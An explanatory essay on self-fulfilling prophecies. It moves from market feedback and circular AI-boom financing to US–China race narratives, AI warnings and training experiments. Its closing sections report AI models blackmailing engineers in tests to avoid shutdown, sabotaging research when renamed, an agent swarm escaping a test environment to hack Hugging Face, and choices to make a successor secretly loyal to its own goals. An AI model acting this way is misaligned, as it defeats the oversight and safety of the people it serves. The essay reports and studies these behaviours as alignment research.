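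λ(t) = μ + Σ h(t − tᵢ)

Here λ(t) is the rate of price changes at time t, μ is the rate due to outside news, and each earlier change, at time tᵢ, temporarily raises the rate by h. The branching ratio n is the average number of further changes that each change directly triggers. If n is 0.7, each change caused by news leads, on average, to about 2.3 more (0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 + …), so earlier changes trigger 70% of the total.

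Filimonov and Sornette found that n was about 0.3 from 1998 to early 2000 and above 0.7 from 2007. It reached 0.95 during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading drove prices down within minutes. Prices had fallen by a similar amount on 27 April 2010, after a rating agency downgraded Greece's debt, but n had hardly changed. So n seems to distinguish falls caused by news from self-reinforcing ones.

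The long-term rise in n is less convincing. Filimonov and Sornette used windows of 10 to 30 minutes, so they treated any reaction to events before the window as news. If traders took hours to react in 1998 and seconds in 2010, n would rise even if total feedback stayed the same. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) reproduces their results with a simpler method and calls for a measure that accounts for time scale.

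In any case, n does not measure the kind of boom Soros describes. It was lowest during the last phase of the dot-com bubble, and Filimonov and Sornette explain that herding in that bubble took place over years. The value of n also does not show whether prices changed the companies themselves, which is the part of Soros's theory that matters most for AI.

### The loop in the AI boom

People who call the AI boom reflexive usually have a feedback loop in mind. High valuations and cheap credit let companies build data centres. The extra computing power helps them develop better models, the models bring in revenue, and the revenue attracts more investment.

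Good evidence supports the first links. US private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Meta has announced plans to sell nearly $98 billion of shares to pay for its AI spending.

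The next link has at least one clear example. DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) recounts how ChatGPT's success brought its developer, OpenAI, $10 billion from Microsoft, which helped OpenAI build more powerful models. OpenAI in turn became a major customer of Microsoft's cloud business.

AI companies differ from the mortgage trust, whose earnings per share rose only because new shareholders overpaid. AI companies use investors' money to build something that other people may want to buy. It is hard to tell how much of their revenue comes from these buyers and how much comes from money that investors have already put into the sector.

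### Following one circular deal

In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which needed Nvidia's chips for its data centres. *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* (Kahn, 2025) cites a New Street Research estimate that every $10 billion Nvidia invested would lead to $35 billion of chip purchases or lease payments. The table shows a simplified version of the deal in which OpenAI buys the chips directly.

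| | Nvidia's accounts | OpenAI's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys $10bn of OpenAI shares | $10bn less cash, $10bn more in investments | $10bn more cash, $10bn more shareholders' equity |
| OpenAI spends that $10bn on chips | $10bn of revenue | $10bn less cash, $10bn more equipment |
| OpenAI spends another $25bn on chips | $25bn of revenue | $25bn more equipment, paid for with money from elsewhere |

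After the first two steps, Nvidia has its cash back and owns the shares. In effect, it has swapped chips for part of OpenAI. The revenue is real in the sense that Nvidia delivered the chips, but no outside customer has paid for anything yet. Nvidia's money covers only 29% of the $35 billion. The rest has to come from OpenAI's users, other investors or lenders.

The planned leases complicate this because Nvidia would still own the chips OpenAI rents and bear the cost as they lose value. This arrangement would improve OpenAI's results but leave Nvidia with the chips if demand disappoints.

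Nvidia's support also lowers its customers' borrowing costs. Kahn reports that start-ups building data centres have paid up to 15% interest, against 6–9% for a company like Microsoft, and that OpenAI and the cloud company CoreWeave could borrow at close to Microsoft's rates with Nvidia's backing. On $10 billion of debt, a cut from 15% to 9% saves $600 million a year. This is an example of Soros's credit channel, because lenders' confidence in Nvidia lowers its customers' interest costs and makes them more likely to be able to repay.

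The $100 billion deal was only a letter of intent, and by early 2026 it had shrunk to a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). In August 2026 DW described reports that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee almost $250 billion for an OpenAI data-centre project. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* that the figure had dropped to under $120 billion within two weeks.

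A guarantee costs Nvidia little unless OpenAI fails to pay. But that is most likely to happen if demand for AI collapses, when Nvidia's own sales would be falling too. Nvidia has similarly agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to anyone else.

Suppliers also financed their customers before the dot-com crash. Kahn reports that loans from the top five telecom equipment makers to their customers exceeded 123% of the lenders' combined earnings. Many of the customers went bankrupt, leaving the equipment makers with the bad debts. Kahn thought such financing accounted for a fairly small share of Nvidia's revenue in September 2025, though it was hard to measure because many deals were too small for Nvidia to disclose individually.

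### Is it a bubble?

Owen Lamont, a fund manager and former finance professor, looks for four signs of a bubble: overvaluation, bubble beliefs, an inflow of new money, and companies selling their own shares. In January 2026 he said there was no AI bubble, because companies were still buying back their shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* that by November Lamont put the chance of a bubble in US shares at 70%. Companies had issued a net $2.4 trillion of shares over the previous year.

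Most of that figure comes from SpaceX, which went public in June and which Lamont counts at its full value of $2.2 trillion. Without it, net issuance was $192 billion. The seven largest technology companies issued $276 billion, so the other companies together bought back about $84 billion more than they issued. This means executives in general were not rushing to sell shares. Lamont isn't sure whether the technology companies sold shares because they were overpriced or because they needed money for data centres. The motive hardly matters for Soros's theory, since the high share price helps pay for construction either way.

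Economists at Cambridge and London Business School produced a more alarming estimate. They used language models to score about 796,000 articles published in *The Economist* from 1843 to 2013 for signs of speculation, then extended the resulting index to September 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, reports a 97% probability of an AI bubble, compared with 94% for the dot-com period.

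The 97% estimate is the highest of three results. The other two models give about 40%, according to both Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026) and Sputnik's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, also reports that press coverage implied, on average, a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed only 5.7% of the time. The economists reply that what matters is whether the warnings are stronger than usual, and that a crash followed whenever the index rose above 40–50%. But they chose their method knowing when the crashes had happened, so this record is weaker evidence than forecasts made in advance.

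The main argument against a bubble is that customers want the product. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a technology strategist at the bank ING, told DW that "genuine demand" supports the investment, even if some companies disappoint. Gary Tan, a fund manager at Allspring, pointed to the strong finances of the companies funding most of the investment. These companies could survive a bust, which is reassuring for the financial system, but their data centres may still be unprofitable.

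Both sides could be right, because a technology can succeed while its investors lose money. EconoFact, an economics website, calls this a profitability bust, in which the technology brings real gains but companies can't turn enough of them into profit to repay the investment. After the dot-com peak in March 2000, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares lost nearly 80% and took 15 years to recover, according to The Daily Star's *There’s no such thing as a ‘good’ bubble*. Yet the fibre-optic cables laid during the boom later carried Netflix and YouTube. The AI boom may leave less behind, since its chips lose their value quickly.

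### Do warnings of a bubble move the market?

If belief drives a boom, warnings might end it. AI shares fell in autumn 2026, and on 5 November the Nasdaq dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Later that month the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures.

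The order of events suggests that the best-known warnings didn't cause the fall. Lamont's 70% estimate appeared on 18 November, and *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026) publicised the *Economist* index on 25 November. CEIBS's *AI Bubble* notes that the Bank of England warned in October 2025 that share prices might fall. That warning had no obvious effect, and the Nasdaq set its record a year later. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), attributed the drop to worries about financing, about returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction.

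Historical data show a link between bubble talk and returns, but not which causes which. Mai and Pukthuanthong (2021), in *Economic Narratives and Market Outcomes*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and found that *Wall Street Journal* talk of a stock bubble predicted lower returns. *The power of narratives in the US stock market* reports a difference of 4.6% over the following year. Journalists may have frightened investors, or they may have noticed that shares were expensive.

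Some apparent false alarms may have been self-defeating prophecies, which prevented a crash by leading companies to borrow less. That could explain part of the gap between 20% and 5.7%, though warning too often probably explains more.

### Data that could separate belief from demand

The most useful figure would be the share of AI revenue that investors' money pays for. To calculate it, an analyst could treat the whole AI sector as one company and exclude sales between its parts. Suppose a cloud company receives $10 billion from an AI developer and spends $8 billion of it on chips, while the developer earns $3 billion from its users. The three companies report $21 billion of revenue, but only $3 billion comes from outside the sector. Some of that $3 billion may also be investors' money if the users include start-ups funded by venture capital.

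The analyst would also need to know how this outside revenue responds when funding gets scarcer. In ordinary growth, households and established businesses would keep buying AI services after a fall in share prices, as long as the services' quality and prices stayed the same. In a reflexive boom, start-ups would run out of money and cut their spending, and developers that had sold below cost would have to raise prices and would lose customers. Company accounts for the quarters after November 2026 could begin to show which is happening, provided they separate customers financed by the seller from other customers.

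## Evidence from race narratives, AI warnings and training experiments

Beliefs about rivals can also affect how fast AI develops. A race narrative is the public claim that states or companies are competing to reach advanced AI first. It may work like the expectation of war in Merton's example, where two nations arm because each expects the other to attack. But countries also race when they have good reasons to, even without such a narrative. A simple game-theory model separates the two cases.

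### When a story can start a race

Suppose two countries each choose between restraint and racing. The table shows what a country gets from each choice.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability the country assigns to its rival showing restraint. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if 4p is at least 2 + p, which means that p must be at least two-thirds.

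If each country thinks the other is 80% likely to restrain, restraint has an expected payoff of 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both restrain and each gets 4. If a story that the other side is racing lowers that estimate to 60%, restraint has an expected payoff of 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race and each gets 2. The story was false when it began to spread, and the countries made it true by acting on it. A country may race without believing the story if it thinks its rival believes it.

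If the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every possible p. Both countries then race whatever they believe, so the story is accurate but has no effect on their choices.

A story can also change how much people think they would gain by racing alone. If that payoff is w, restraint requires trust (p) of at least 2/(6 − w). Raising w from 3 to 3.5 raises the trust needed from two-thirds to 80%, and if w is above 4, no amount of trust is enough. Telling leaders that the first country to build advanced AI will dominate the world could therefore start a race even if they trust their rival as much as before.

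### Did Americans create the US–China race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, concludes that the narrative that China is racing the US to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and largely agree. They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and that groups with inside information and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before.

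American policy documents use the language of a race. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most competent people at most cognitive tasks. The Trump administration named its 2025 policy *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*.

According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not appear to be trying to beat the US to superintelligence, at least in public. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping said AI must develop under human control when he visited Washington in September 2026, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity. Public statements are weak evidence, though, because a government with a secret programme might say the same things.

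In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned about the dangers of race rhetoric but accepted that it reflected real changes. Companies were competing for a limited pool of researchers, and China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership in AI. This is compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's later argument, because a country can want to lead in AI without racing to build superintelligence. The dispute is about whether a race to build superintelligence exists.

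The US has not always behaved as if the winner of the AI race would dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the winner would dominate would be unlikely to help its rival in this way.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue". The agreement suggests that both see some benefit in cooperating, but it requires little of them and sets no limits, so even countries determined to race could have signed it.

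On this evidence, the race narrative has probably intensified a rivalry that already existed. American officials have used it to argue for faster development and less regulation. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to race in response. That would complete the self-fulfilling prophecy, but there is little public evidence that this has happened.

### Have warnings sped up AI?

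People who warn that AI could be dangerous also tell others how powerful it could be. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

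The history gives this some support. DeepMind's founders met the investor Peter Thiel in 2010 through the Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky had helped found, and Thiel became one of their first backers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The next year Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Fear of what a rival might do with AI thus helped create another competitor when they and others launched OpenAI that December.

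Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set out to build AI more carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

These cases show that warnings influenced who built advanced AI, but not how much sooner it arrived. Researchers in Toronto set off the boom in neural networks in 2012 with a program that recognised images, and a team at Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Neither group needed Yudkowsky's warnings. Altman's remark is also a jab at a critic, and he offered no estimate of the effect. It seems plausible that the warnings sped up AI, but not that they were the reason it exists.

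The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, combines a warning with a race narrative. It describes American and Chinese companies racing to build superintelligence, with human extinction as one possible ending. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that people sometimes present a recommendation as a prediction in the hope of making it come true. It adds, "We emphatically are not doing this", but a forecast can change events regardless of its authors' intentions.

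The AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks. US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the US could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might carry on. In the game's terms, Vance doubted that p was high enough. Some critics thought this showed that readers had learned to fear China more than AI. Others were encouraged that he hadn't ruled out a pause.

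The American race narrative predates *AI 2027*. The commission had called for its Manhattan Project five months earlier, and Trump had ordered officials to draw up the Action Plan in January 2025. The scenario may have strengthened the narrative, made some officials more worried about losing control of AI, or both.

### The September 2026 calls to slow down

Some warnings are meant to be self-defeating, because the people who make them want to prevent what they forecast. In summer 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thought AI was progressing much faster because it was helping to build its successors.

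Amodei therefore asked companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, coordinating limits on progress among companies in democratic countries, and seeking agreements with authoritarian governments.

In the game, a warning that a race would be disastrous lowers the value of racing when the other side races too. If that value falls from 2 to 1, restraint is worthwhile when p is at least one-half instead of two-thirds. Evaluators could raise p itself by letting each company check whether the others were keeping their promises.

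Martin (2026) reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with Amodei within a day. Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But assurance would not help in a strict prisoner's dilemma, the version of the game where racing alone yields 5, because a company would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. If assurance would persuade the companies to slow down, they are in the first version, where a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

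On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. On the same day OpenAI launched products designed to act more independently, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. However, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

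By November Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators, and Amodei was calling for laws, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. The companies had accepted more oversight, at least on paper, but two months after the warning Amodei was still asking for the slowdown.

Amodei's warning may not have caused even the oversight, because the Hugging Face attack alarmed many other people and might have led to the accord without his essay. If no swarm takes over the internet by September 2027, his supporters and critics can still disagree about whether the warning worked or was wrong from the start.

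The other cases have the same problem. Nobody can rerun 2015 without Yudkowsky's warnings, or the past decade of US–China relations without the race narrative. The people involved may not know what they would otherwise have done, and many have an interest in claiming credit or assigning blame. Dates can rule out some causes, as they do for *AI 2027* and the Action Plan, but they can't show what would have happened without the remaining causes.

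### Training the same model on different stories

Language models allow a better test because researchers can train several copies and change only the training text. Models learn by predicting text, including what people write about AI. The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis is that training a model on descriptions of misbehaving AI makes it more likely to misbehave.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled study of this. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. The baseline model learned from ordinary text, mostly from the web. For another model, the researchers filtered out most text about AI, which was about 9% of the total. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus AI-written documents, which made up about 1% of their training data.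 One model's documents described AI systems misbehaving, and the other's described them behaving well.

The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios and asked them to choose between an aligned action, which respects the developers' goals and human oversight, and a misaligned one. In one scenario, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 held-out scenarios.

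| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model best supports the hypothesis because it made fewer misaligned choices on both sets of questions. However, the filter removed favourable and neutral writing about AI as well as warnings and stories about evil robots. The result suggests that writing about AI makes models behave worse overall, but it doesn't show that the negative portrayals are responsible.

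Adding more stories about misaligned AI, which tests the hypothesis more directly, had a much weaker effect. The score rose from 45% to 51%, but the rise disappeared on the held-out questions. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so both figures are close to chance.

The effect reversed after post-training, the stage in which developers train a model to be helpful and safe. All four models went through the same post-training, after which the one trained on more text about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. But they also report that adding such text in other ways causes a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

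The benefit of good examples lasted better through post-training. When the researchers also instructed the post-trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, versus 34% for the baseline. Adding good examples worked about as well alone as it did combined with filtering the text. Developers who worry about self-fulfilling misalignment therefore don't need to remove warnings about AI from their training data.

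All these figures come from multiple-choice questions, which measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose. A model may act differently when it has a real task and tools to carry it out.

### Why did Claude blackmail people?

In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's explanation, given in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is that later training had mostly failed to prevent the behaviour, rather than accidentally encouraging it. Claude 4's safety training consisted largely of conversations and did not cover situations in which the model used tools on its own. In such situations, Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in that story to do. Kutasov and colleagues think it most likely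 learned these expectations from science fiction.

Their most direct evidence about the cause comes from a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that the model was playing a character, and that it associated worse behavior with a typical AI than with Claude. But the result doesn't show where that association came from. It could have come from science fiction, AI safety research, or accounts of how people behave when threatened.

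The evidence that training documents can improve a model's behavior is stronger. Anthropic trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (the company's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) and on stories about AIs behaving well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Training that didn't involve stories about AI also worked. Across three tests, including one for blackmail, Sonnet 4 originally misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set. Kutasov and colleagues achieved the same improvement with a set 28 times smaller, in which an AI advised users facing ethical dilemmas.

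Ethical advice can also stop the blackmail, so the success of the good stories doesn't prove that bad stories caused it. To test whether they did, researchers would have to remove only the negative portrayals of AI from the training text, retrain the model from scratch, and see whether it still blackmailed anyone. Each of Tice and colleagues' small models took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, and a model as capable as Claude would need far more.
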